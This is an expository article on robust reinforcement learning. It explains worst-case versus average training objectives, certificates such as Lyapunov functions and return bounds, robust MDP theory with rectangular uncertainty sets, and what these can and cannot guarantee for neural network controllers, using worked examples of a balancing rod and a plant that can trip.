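# Robust reinforcement learning: what worst-case training objectives deliver and what they can guarantee

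## What does it mean for a learned controller to be robust, and what would count as a certificate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Robots that walk or handle objects often learn this way, usually in a simulator, because practice on real hardware is expensive. No simulator matches the hardware exactly, so a controller that does well in simulation may fail on the machine. Robust reinforcement learning tries to prevent such failures by training the controller against the worst case in a set of possible conditions.

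Robust reinforcement learning draws largely on robust optimisation and on H-infinity control, a school of control engineering from the 1980s that limits how strongly any disturbance can affect a system. *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), defines robustness as the ability to cope with variation or uncertainty in the environment, and adds that designers pursue it with respect to specific uncertainties. A claim of robustness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the uncertainty, because a controller can be robust to a change of weight and still fail when a sensor is faulty.

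### A rod on a motor

A rod standing upright on a motor illustrates the basic terms. The motor pushes the rod one way or the other many times a second. The *state* is the information that predicts what happens next. For a real rod, this is the tilt and the speed of falling, but this simplified version uses only the tilt, $x$, in degrees. The *action* $u$ is the push. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the controller observes into an action. In most current research the policy is a neural network, but the rod's policy needs only a single number, $k$. The controller pushes back by $k$ times the tilt, so $u = -kx$.

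Suppose that the next tilt is $2x + u$, so the tilt doubles at every step when the motor does nothing. This best guess about the physical system is the *nominal dynamics*. The policy and the rod, each responding to the other, form the *closed loop*, in which the next tilt is $(2-k)x$. With $k = 1.5$ the tilt halves at each step and the rod comes upright, but with $k = 0.5$ the tilt grows by half at each step and the rod falls.

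Let the reward at each step be $-(x^2 + u^2)$, a penalty for leaning and for effort. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $T$ the length of the run, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over chance events. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

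### Three places where reality departs from training

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than sixty simulated control tasks and sorted the possible disruptions by where they enter the loop. The dynamics may differ from the nominal ones: in one of their examples a simulated robot's torso length shifts from 0.3 to 0.5, in others the wind or the friction changes. The action may change between the controller's command and its execution, because a motor is weak or faulty. Or the observation may be wrong, through sensor noise or delay, while the true state stays what it was. (The benchmark can also corrupt the reward signal, but a finished policy no longer uses that.)

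All three fit into one line for the rod. Let $a$ be the factor by which the tilt grows without a push, $b$ the fraction of the commanded push that the motor delivers, and $e$ the sensor's error:

$$x_{\text{next}} = a\,x - b\,k\,(x + e)$$

Training assumed $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $e = 0$. Suppose $k$ stays at 1.5 and only one of these numbers changes at a time. If the real rod has $a = 2.6$, or if the motor delivers only 60 per cent of each push, the tilt grows by 10 per cent a step and the rod falls. If the sensor reads one degree too high, the rod settles three degrees off upright. A constant sensor error is fairly harmless in this toy example, but that does not carry over to neural network policies. On simulated control tasks, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found that agents tolerated disturbed actions fairly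 well and were more sensitive to disturbed dynamics and observations.

Moos and colleagues point out that a fault in any part of the loop changes the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and the chosen action, from those the policy was trained on.

### Average and worst case

The most common response is *domain randomisation*. For each training run the simulator draws its physical parameters at random, and the policy learns to do well across the draws. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, gives masses, friction coefficients and time delays as typical parameters. If $\xi$ stands for one draw, $\rho$ for the distribution that the designer chose, and $J(\pi, \xi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in that simulator, the objective (which *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) spells out in nearly this form) is

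$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \rho}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

The worst-case objective replaces the average with a minimum. The designer writes down an *uncertainty set* $U$, the collection of dynamics that the policy has to withstand, and looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{p \in U} \; J(\pi, p)$$

A *robust MDP* is an MDP whose transition probabilities may be any member of such a set. Solving one is computationally intractable in general, so the standard theory assumes a rectangular set, in which the worst case for one state does not constrain the worst case for another. The minimum is taken only over the dynamics, and $J(\pi, p)$ is still an average over the random outcomes under each $p$.

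In a hypothetical example, one policy earns a return of 1,000 in nine simulators and 100 in a tenth, while another earns 800 in all ten. Domain randomisation selects the first policy because its average return is higher, at 910 against 800. The worst-case objective selects the second because its lowest return is 800, against 100 for the first.

Whether to optimise average or worst-case performance depends on the use. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) considers the average acceptable where experience shows that it carries over to the real system, but not where safety or regulation requires good performance in conditions that have little weight in the average and can't be tested sufficiently. A good average also doesn't ensure a good worst case. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) trained policies by domain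 randomisation over the whole uncertainty set and found that their worst-case scores varied enormously between training runs that differed only in their random seed. On one simulated walking task, the normalised worst-case score was −0.43 ± 0.96.

Moos and colleagues note that the worst-case objective tends to produce cautious policies with mediocre performance everywhere, and that a non-robust policy does better where the nominal model is already close to reality. This is one reason engineers still optimise averages. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) optimises a controller's average return over a family of simulated systems. It notes that a wider family covers larger modelling errors but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024)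 combines the two approaches by sampling simulators, as domain randomisation does, and adding an adjustable degree of pessimism to the learner's estimates of future reward. This pushes the policy towards the worst case, but the objective is still a pessimistic average rather than a minimum.

### What a certificate consists of

Both formulas describe the goal of training, but neither gives reason to believe that training achieved it. Establishing that requires a *certificate*, a proof that a stated property of the closed loop holds for every condition in a stated set. Others must be able to check the proof without trusting the training run.

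Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose much the same division for AI systems in general. They call for a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable), and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They also accept a sound bound on the probability of failure in place of an absolute proof.

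The rod with $k = 1.5$ has a short certificate. The set of conditions is every growth factor $a$ from 1.7 to 2.3, with a sound motor and an accurate sensor. The claim is that the tilt $x$ shrinks to zero. The check uses $V = x^2$. The next tilt is $(a - 1.5)x$, which is between 0.2 and 0.8 times the present tilt, so $V$ falls to at most 0.64 of its value at every step, even if $a$ varies within its range during the run. This check needs only arithmetic, and it is the same whether the number 1.5 came from a textbook, a neural network or a guess.

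$V$ is a *Lyapunov function*. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes such a function as a generalised energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. A system that has one must settle at the target. The survey also covers *barrier functions*, which prove that the system never enters a forbidden region. A barrier function marks the edge of a safe region and decreases wherever the system touches that edge, so no run can cross it. The rod's arithmetic also gives a barrier, since a rod that starts within ten degrees of upright never leaves that band.

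Finding a Lyapunov function for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking one is generally easier. The same is true of proofs. *Provably safe systems* (2023) uses this to argue that people need to understand only a short verifier program, perhaps a few hundred lines long, and can leave finding the proof to a powerful machine they do not understand.

The certificate still depends on trusting the set of conditions. A real rod with $a = 2.6$ will fall, and the proof above remains correct because it never covered that rod. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the world model include every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. For a physical controller, somebody has to measure the machine and justify the range, because mathematics alone cannot establish it.

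### A bound on return is not a proof of stability

Two kinds of certificate are easy to confuse. One gives a lower bound on the return. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies a number that a policy's return cannot fall below under any allowed perturbation of its observations, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) does the same for a return that also penalises variability. The other kind proves stability, as the rod's certificate does. Because the return is discounted, a lower bound on it does not imply stability.

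Control engineers have long known this from the linear quadratic regulator, the textbook problem with linear dynamics and a squared penalty, which includes the rod. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a two-dimensional state in which the controller with the lowest discounted cost makes the system unstable for every discount factor from 0.02 to 0.12, although the system is stable on either side of that interval. The paper's formulas can be worked by hand for the rod. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the best push-back is $k \approx 0.618$, which lets the tilt grow by 38 per cent a step. The table compares this push-back with $k = 1.5$ for a rod that starts one degree off upright.

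| Push-back $k$ | Return at $a = 2$ | Lowest return for $a$ from 1.7 to 2.3 | Tilt after ten steps at $a = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.618 | −2.24 | −3.18 | 25 degrees |
| 1.5 | −3.42 | −3.73 | 0.001 degrees |

The policy that lets the rod fall has the better nominal return and the better worst-case return, and a valid certificate could prove the latter. Discounting shrinks the penalty for a large tilt faster than the tilt grows, so the fall barely affects the return.

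A discount factor of 0.2 is far below the values near 0.99 that practitioners usually choose, and de Brusse and colleagues cite a result that stability always returns once the factor is close enough to 1. The threshold depends on the system, and for the rod it is one third. For a rod whose tilt grows by only 1 per cent a step, with a cost that weighs effort ten thousand times as heavily as tilt, the same formulas give a threshold of about 0.98, which is close to the values practitioners use. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) similarly concludes that, in continuous time, a learner that discounts the future too quickly becomes myopic, and its policy offers no guarantee about long-term behaviour.

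Stability is in turn a poor guide to return. A push-back of 2.9 also stabilises the nominal rod, but the rod swings from side to side in shrinking arcs and the return is about −11.2.

### Why a search for failures gives the wrong bound

Now fix a finished policy $\pi$ and an uncertainty set $U$. Its *worst-case return* is

$$J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) = \min_{p \in U} J(\pi, p)$$

Suppose that somebody searches $U$ for conditions that hurt the policy and comes back with $\hat p$, the most damaging ones found. A minimum is never larger than any of the values it ranges over, so $J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) \le J(\pi, \hat p)$. A certificate on return supplies a number $L$ that lies at or below $J(\pi, p)$ for every $p$ in $U$, and therefore at or below the smallest of them. Together:

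$$L \;\le\; J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi, \hat p)$$

The search bounds the worst case from above. Anyone who has to rely on the policy needs the bound from below.

Suppose a policy scores 900 against an *adversary*, a second policy trained to lower the controller's return. Another team then trains a different adversary against the same policy and lowers the score to 300. The policy's worst-case return was at most 300 all along, and the 900 mostly reflected how weak the first adversary was. A third team might lower the score to 50. Training adversaries can therefore disprove a lower bound on return, as the 300 disproves "never below 500", but it cannot prove one such as "never below 200", however many adversaries fail to break it.

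Li and colleagues recount how researchers proposed training methods to defend policies against corrupted observations, and others then devised attacks adapted to those defences. They consider certification attractive because it could end this cycle. Dalrymple and colleagues see the same problem with testing AI systems by attacking them, because the testers may miss a serious fault and a later adversary may be more skilled than they were.

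If $U$ has only a handful of members and the search evaluates every one, the smallest value is provably the worst case. But physical quantities such as friction vary continuously, so a search over them always leaves some conditions untried. Also, $J(\pi, \hat p)$ is an average over random outcomes, and testers estimate it from a limited number of runs, so even the upper bound holds only up to sampling error.

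The inequality applies directly to robust training with a neural network. The worst-case objective contains a minimum over $U$, and a training algorithm that cannot compute this minimum uses a search instead, typically a learned adversary. The final training score then has the form $J(\pi, \hat p)$. A high score may mean that the policy is strong or that the search was poor, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

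Searching for attacks becomes informative once a certificate exists. Wu and colleagues attacked policies whose return they had already certified and compared the resulting returns with the certified floor. If the floor is 250 and the best attack lowers the return to 300, the worst case is known to within 50. If the floor is 20 and the best attack still reaches only 300, either the attack was weak or the proof was loose, and finding out which takes a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

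## What does robust MDP theory guarantee, and on what conditions?

Searching an uncertainty set for damaging conditions gives only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return. If the states and actions are finite and the set has a suitable structure, an algorithm can compute the worst case itself, which supplies the missing lower bound. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) traces this work to 1973. Its modern form comes from *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), which independently extended dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an ordinary MDP, to transition probabilities that are known only roughly.

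### A plant that can trip

Dynamic programming works with the *value* of a state, which is the expected return from that state onwards. For example, a plant can be running or tripped. While it runs, the operator chooses between two actions at every step. The cautious action earns a reward of 1 and keeps the plant running with probability 0.97. The aggressive action earns 1.3 and keeps it running with probability 0.95. A tripped plant stays tripped and earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.95.

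If the operator always takes the same action, with reward $r$ and probability $q$ of running on, the value $v$ of the running state is this step's reward plus the discounted value of still running at the next step:

$$v = r + \gamma q v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{r}{1-\gamma q}$$

Now suppose the designer doesn't trust the two probabilities. The cautious action has a long record, so its probability might be as low as 0.95. The aggressive action has a short record, so its probability might be as low as 0.85.

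| Action | Reward per step | Nominal probability | Nominal value | Lowest probability in the set | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 1 | 0.97 | 12.7 | 0.95 | 10.3 |
| Aggressive | 1.3 | 0.95 | 13.3 | 0.85 | 6.8 |

The cautious action returns about 4 per cent less than the aggressive one if the nominal model is right, but its guaranteed worst-case return is higher by half.

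### The robust Bellman operator

In the plant only one state calls for a decision, so comparing two formulas is enough. With many states, the value of each depends on the values of the others, and the worst case at one state depends on how bad the next states are. The *robust Bellman operator* handles this. It takes a guess $v$ at the value of every state and returns an improved guess:

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in U(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

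Here $U(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. For each action, an imagined opponent picks the distribution in $U(s,a)$ that minimizes the reward plus the discounted future value. The controller then picks the action with the largest minimum. The ordinary Bellman operator is the same formula without the minimum.

*Robust value iteration* applies $T$ repeatedly. For the plant, starting from zero, the value of the running state rises to 1.30, 2.35, 3.20, 3.89 and eventually 10.26. The aggressive action is better in the first three rounds, because the extra 0.3 outweighs the higher risk of a trip when only a few steps can be lost. Once the running state is worth more than about 3.16, the cautious action is better and remains so.

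This process always settles because $T$ is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Iyengar's proof is short. Take two guesses $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $d$ at every state. For a given state and action, let $p$ be the distribution that is worst for $w$. The worst distribution for $v$ does at least as much damage to $v$ as $p$ does, so the minimum for $v$ is no higher than the score that $p$ gives with $v$. Replacing $w$ by $v$ inside that score changes it by at most $\gamma d$, because the future value enters multiplied by $\gamma$ and averaged over next states. So the minimum for $v$ exceeds the minimum for $w$ by at most $\gamma d$, and the same argument with the roles exchanged gives the other direction. If every action's score moves by at most $\gamma d$, the best score does too. Hence

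$$\max_s |(Tv)(s) - (Tw)(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |v(s) - w(s)|$$

So exactly one $v^*$ satisfies $Tv^* = v^*$, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. For the plant, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 within 136 rounds, though 67 are enough.

The contraction argument needs only the separate sets $U(s,a)$. The operator lets the opponent minimise separately for every state and action, and a set of dynamics is *rectangular* if all of those separate choices can occur together in one member of the set. When the set is rectangular, $v^*(s)$ is the highest worst-case return that any policy can secure from state $s$. Iyengar proves that a fixed rule that picks one action for each state can do as well as any policy that uses memory or randomness, and that choosing the action that attains the maximum in $Tv^*$ gives such a rule.

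### The lower bound and its limits

The same theory gives a certificate for any fixed policy $\pi$, including one that came from somewhere else entirely. Suppose that a table of numbers $v$ satisfies, at every state,

$$v(s) \le \min_{p \in U(s,\pi(s))} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,\pi(s),s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

Then the return of $\pi$ from state $s$ is at least $v(s)$ for all dynamics in the set. Substituting the inequality into its own right-hand side $n$ times gives the worst-case reward over $n$ steps plus a remainder that carries a factor $\gamma^n$ and vanishes as $n$ grows. Iyengar shows that the true worst-case return is the largest table that passes this test, so any smaller table that passes is a valid but looser bound. For the cautious policy, suppose the proposed values are 10.25 for the running state and zero for the tripped one. The right-hand side for the running state is $1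 + 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 10.25 = 10.2506$, which exceeds 10.25, so that state passes.

The bound also covers a plant that changes while it runs. Iyengar distinguishes a *static* opponent, which must use the same distribution every time the controller returns to a state and action, from a *dynamic* one, which may choose a new distribution on each visit. He proves that the dynamic opponent can do no more harm than the static one against a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A cautious plant whose probability varies between 0.95 and 0.97 therefore still earns at least 10.3, the same bound as for a fixed probability in that range.

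The guarantee does not cover conditions outside the uncertainty set. If the true probability for the cautious action is 0.94, the return is 9.3, below the guaranteed 10.3.

Even when the true model lies inside the uncertainty set, a bound on return does not guarantee safety, just as it did not prove that the rod was stable. If the plant has a 0.95 probability of staying running at each step, it trips after twenty steps on average and has a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. At the nominal probability of 0.97, that chance is only 4.8 per cent.

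If the operator cares about survival, the designer can optimise for it directly. Iyengar's recursion also works over a fixed number of steps with a reward at the end, so the designer can set the reward to 1 if the plant is still running after step 100 and all other rewards to zero. The recursion then returns the guaranteed probability of survival, which for the cautious action is the same 0.6 per cent. Guaranteeing 99 per cent over 100 steps would require the lowest per-step survival probability in the uncertainty set to be about 0.9999.

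### What rectangularity assumes

The literature uses two versions of the rectangularity assumption. An uncertainty set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if the opponent can choose the distribution for each state-action pair independently. It is *s-rectangular* if the choices are independent across states but may be linked across actions in the same state.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), gives a small example of a machine with two buttons. One button leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and the machine then returns to the start. The designer does not know which button leads to which state. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy designed with that knowledge would have a discounted return of 9.74.

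| What the opponent may do | Best policy | Guaranteed return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose each button's outcome separately ((s,a)-rectangular) | None helps | 0 |
| Choose one number $p$ between 0 and 1: the first button is good with probability $p$, the second with probability $1-p$ (s-rectangular) | Toss a coin at every visit | 4.87 |
| Choose which button is good, once | Toss a coin at the first visit, then keep to the good button | 9.27 |

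The (s,a)-rectangular set has to contain every combination of outcomes, including both buttons being bad, which the designer knows can't happen. The opponent always chooses that combination. Linking the two buttons through $p$ rules it out, but the opponent can still set $p$ to one half, which makes the controller's observations useless. Learning from the first press helps only when the set contains exactly the two possible machines.

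All three guarantees hold for the real machine, because each larger set contains the smaller ones. Enlarging a set until it is rectangular keeps the lower bound valid but may make it too low to be useful, which is what *conservatism* means here. The enlargement is large when one hidden quantity, such as wear or temperature, affects many states at once, because a rectangular opponent can choose a worn machine in one state and a new one in the next.

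The coin toss is typical of s-rectangular sets. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, note that the optimal policies for such a set may all be randomised, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular set always has a deterministic optimal policy. They add that s-rectangular sets usually lead to better policies when the sets are built from data. Grand-Clément points out that random decisions are hard to justify to the people who have to carry them out, such as doctors.

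The difference is whether the opponent sees the controller's action before choosing. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, notes that papers often leave this assumption implicit, though it changes the guarantee. In the survey's example, with payoffs of 50 and 100, the guaranteed expected reward is 55 if the opponent sees the action and 75 if not. Anyone relying on a certificate based on an s-rectangular set therefore needs to check whether the real disturbance can respond to the action the controller has just taken.

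### Why the general problem is hard

The 2013 version of *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, first version 2010) shows that, for general uncertainty sets, finding the worst-case return is NP-hard even when the policy is fixed. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, so computing with the linked set itself is not, in general, a practical way to avoid the conservatism.

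Ou and Bi prove hardness by translating a logic puzzle into a robust MDP. The puzzle is made of clauses containing true-or-false variables, and each clause becomes a state. By choosing the transition probabilities in a state, the opponent in effect declares the variables in that clause true or false. The puzzle is hard because a variable that appears in several clauses must have the same value in all of them, so the opponent's choice in one state restricts its choices in others. If no two clauses share a variable, the opponent can choose separately in each state, which is the rectangularity condition, and the problem becomes easy.

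Grand-Clément shows that with a general uncertainty set, the best policy may also need to remember the past, as the last row of the table illustrates. There may also be no single policy that is best from every starting distribution, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one.

This result matters for certificates because computing a finished policy's exact worst-case return over a linked set may be infeasible. Enlarging the set until it is rectangular gives a lower bound that is easy to compute but possibly far too low. Intermediate structures listed by Ho and colleagues include sets in which a few underlying factors drive all the probabilities, and sets that link the transition probabilities of different states in restricted ways. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) examines which structures allow the step-by-step calculation. According to Ho and colleagues'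 summary, the two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only ones that allow it for every choice of rewards.

### Building the set from data

The guarantee depends on the uncertainty set, so the choice of set needs a justification, which usually comes from data on past transitions. Ou and Bi explain that estimating the transition probabilities and optimising against the estimate is not enough, because the optimiser tends to pick actions whose values happen to be overestimated. The policy then performs worse on average than predicted, and in a sequential problem the error does harm at every step.

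Iyengar's construction starts from the observed frequencies. Let $\hat p$ be the frequencies of the next states after one action in one state, recorded $n$ times. The set contains every distribution $p$ that is close to $\hat p$ in *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

$$U(s,a) = \Big\{ p : \sum_{s'} p(s') \log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')} \le t \Big\}, \qquad t = \frac{F^{-1}(\omega)}{2n}$$

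Here $\omega$ is the designer's chosen confidence level, for example 95 per cent, and $F$ is the chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of possible next states minus one. By a standard result in statistics, the true distribution lies in this set with probability close to $\omega$ when $n$ is large.

For the plant, with two possible next states and 95 per cent confidence, $t$ is $1.92/n$. The cautious action's set, which reaches from 0.97 down to 0.95, corresponds to about 334 recorded steps, ten of which ended in a trip. The aggressive action's set, which reaches from 0.95 down to 0.85, corresponds to only about 27 steps, with one or two trips. Quadrupling the cautious action's records would raise the lower end of its set to about 0.96 and the guaranteed return from 10.3 to 11.4. In general, four times as many records halve the width of a set.

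The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Iyengar gives two simpler sets that approximate the relative-entropy set and speed up the calculation. One bounds the *chi-squared distance*, the sum of squared differences, each divided by $\hat p(s')$. The other bounds the *L1 distance*, the sum of absolute differences. Applying all three sets to the same 334 records, with the same $t$, gives these results:

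| Set | Lowest probability for the cautious action | Guaranteed return | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative entropy | 0.950 | 10.3 | about 95% |
| Chi-squared distance | 0.957 | 11.0 | about 83% |
| L1 distance | 0.916 | 7.7 | at least 95% |

The chi-squared set lies inside the relative-entropy set, so it omits some distributions that the data allow and gives a higher guaranteed return. This makes it the opposite of conservative for someone who relies on the guarantee, although Iyengar calls it a conservative approximation. The L1 set is conservative, but it lowers the guaranteed return by a quarter. A certificate should therefore specify the radius and distance measure along with the confidence level.

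Small samples cause a further problem. If the aggressive action never tripped the plant in its 27 recorded steps, $\hat p$ would assign a trip probability of zero. Any distribution that allows a trip would then be infinitely far from $\hat p$ in relative entropy, so the uncertainty set would contain only the distribution under which the plant never trips. If the true trip probability were 0.05 per step, this would happen in about one in four samples of 27 steps. The chi-squared approximation holds only for large samples, and 27 steps is too few.

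The confidence level also applies to one state and one action at a time. A guarantee for the whole policy needs all the relevant sets to contain the truth at once, and since the algorithm chooses the policy after seeing the data, it is safest to count every state and action. With a thousand state-action pairs, 95 per cent confidence in each set leaves almost no confidence in all of them together. A simple correction gives 95 per cent overall by requiring 99.995 per cent for each, which takes about four times as many records to keep the sets the same size. The number of possible next states has a larger effect. Going from two to a thousand takes about 280 times as many records for each state and action to keep the same $t$.

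Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem derive a single region that contains all the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then find the policy with the highest worst-case return over that region. The policy's true return is at least that high with at least the chosen confidence. A guarantee built from data therefore always has the form "with 95 per cent confidence, at least 10.3". It also assumes that the system still behaves as it did when the data were recorded. If a valve has aged since then and the plant's probability has dropped to 0.94, the guarantee may fail however much old data went into it.

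Guaranteeing safety takes far more data than guaranteeing return. A 99 per cent chance of surviving a hundred steps requires a survival probability of 0.9999 at each step, and certifying that at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 recorded steps without a failure.

Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on random problems with 100 or 200 states in which the controller decides when to stop. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy lost about 15 per cent of the return under the nominal model, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies differed in only a few critical states. Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary, and he computed the worst cases over the same sets that the robust policy was optimised for, so the results provide little evidence about performance on a system outside those sets.

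### What the calculation costs

Each round of robust value iteration has to solve a minimisation over distributions for every state and action. This sounds expensive, but for the relative-entropy set it reduces to a search over a single number $\beta$:

$$\min_{p \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,x(s') = \max_{\beta \ge 0} \Big\{ -\beta t - \beta \log \sum_{s'} \hat p(s')\, e^{-x(s')/\beta} \Big\}$$

where $x(s')$ stands for the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, concluded that robustness comes at practically no extra computing cost. Iyengar's timings, for the chi-squared set, are less favourable. With 500 states the robust and the ordinary method needed about the same number of rounds, but the robust one took nearly twice as long. With 2,000 states it took 650 seconds against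 136. He cautions that neither program was optimised.

For s-rectangular sets the minimisation is harder, because the controller may randomise and the opponent's choices for different actions are linked. Ho and colleagues (2026) reduce it to a small number of simpler problems, each of which finds the nearest distribution that satisfies a given constraint. They report solving these robust MDPs several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving ordinary MDPs. This largely removes the practical reason to prefer the more conservative (s,a)-rectangular sets, at least for the families of distances they treat.

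Value iteration only approaches the answer, and whether an algorithm can find it exactly in reasonable time is a separate question. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) settles much of it for (s,a)-rectangular sets with a fixed discount factor. The researchers analyse *policy iteration*, which alternates between computing a policy's exact worst-case value and improving the policy. For sets that bound the L1 distance, or the largest single difference between two distributions, they prove that the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. For sets based on L_p distances with other whole-number values of p, such as the Euclidean distance (p = 2), they prove that deciding whether the worst-case value reaches a given threshold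 is at least as hard as comparing a sum of roots with a whole number. In the Euclidean case these are square roots, and whether an efficient method for that comparison exists has been an open question since 1976.

That hardness matters little for certificates. It arises when the value and the threshold are too close to tell apart without enormous precision, but any table that is slightly too low still passes the inequality test for a lower bound. The discount factor matters more in practice. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 increases one term in Asadi and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds from 58 to 458. It also makes the guarantee more sensitive to the uncertainty set. The same drop in the plant's probability from 0.97 to 0.95 removes a fifth of the cautious action's value at a discount factor of 0.95 and a third at 0.99.

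The number of states is the larger obstacle. Every method here stores a table with one number per state, and the lower bound requires the inequality to hold at every state. A robot with twelve sensor readings, each rounded to one of ten values, has a trillion states, so practitioners approximate the table with a neural network.

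## Which steps of the robust MDP argument fail for a neural network policy?

In a finite robust MDP, an algorithm updates a table of values using the exact worst case in each uncertainty set, repeats this until the values converge, and reads the best policy from the table. The certificate is an inequality that the table satisfies at every state. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* does throughout. A walking robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, so the designer replaces the table with a *value network*, which estimates the return from any state, and usually adds a second network as the policy.

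Every step of the argument changes for a neural network policy, but the consequences differ. If the updates do not converge or the optimiser stops early, the policy may be worse than the best one, but a certificate for it could still exist. The value from training may exceed the policy's true worst-case return if the uncertainty set omits real conditions, the computed minimum is too high, or the inequality fails at some state.

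### Choosing a set for continuous dynamics

In the finite theory, records of past transitions determine the size of each uncertainty set. A continuous system may never visit the same state twice, so its records may contain no repeated trials for estimating transition frequencies. Deep methods usually build the set from a simulator or a learned model instead.

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, use three copies of a simulator that differ in one physical constant. For a cart that balances a pole, the pole is 0.5, 1.9 or 2.1 metres long. The learner acts only in a nominal simulator. For each recorded state and action, all three simulators compute a next state, and the lowest of the three estimated returns enters the training target:

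$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i \in \{1,2,3\}} Q(s'_i, a'_i)$$

Here $s'_i$ is the next state in simulator $i$, $a'_i$ is the policy's action in that state, and $Q$ is a value network that takes a state and an action.

Because the minimum is taken separately for every state and action, the uncertainty set is rectangular. It is too large because it lets the pole change length from one step to the next. It is also too small, because it contains no pole length between or beyond the three, and the worst value of a constant can lie between tested values. For example, a load on a flexible arm may resonate at a stiffness that the designer did not test.

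Mankowitz and colleagues chose the three values by hand, which they describe as common practice. They tested on nine simulated tasks, with five training runs of 30,000 episodes each, and the robust version earned more reward than the ordinary one on held-out settings in all nine. It also outperformed domain randomisation over the same three simulators on the two tasks where they compared them. In seven of the nine tasks, however, every held-out value lay outside the range of the training values. The walking robot, for example, trained with thighs of 0.225 to 0.25 metres and was tested with thighs of 0.35 to 0.4 metres. Even an exact solution of the robust MDP would guarantee nothing outside the training range, so the gain in those tasks is an empirical finding about generalisation. The gain also depended on which training values they chose. For the pole, moving the third training length out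 to 3.5 metres, far beyond the test lengths of 2.0 to 2.3, lowered the robust policy's scores, although they stayed above the ordinary policy's.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses relative entropy, the distance that Iyengar used for finite sets. A deterministic simulator gives exactly one next state, and any other next state is infinitely far from it in relative entropy, so the uncertainty set around it contains only the simulator itself. Kim and Sreenath therefore build the nominal distribution from $K$ deterministic simulators with different physical parameters. A second budget, $\kappa$, limits how far training may shift weight towards the simulators in which the policy does worst.

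The resulting set contains only reweightings of the $K$ next states that the simulators produce. Kim and Sreenath criticise earlier adversarial methods because the worst case may lie between the sampled models, but their own set has the same gap for any finite $K$. They do prove that their objective approaches that of a continuous family of simulators at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$.

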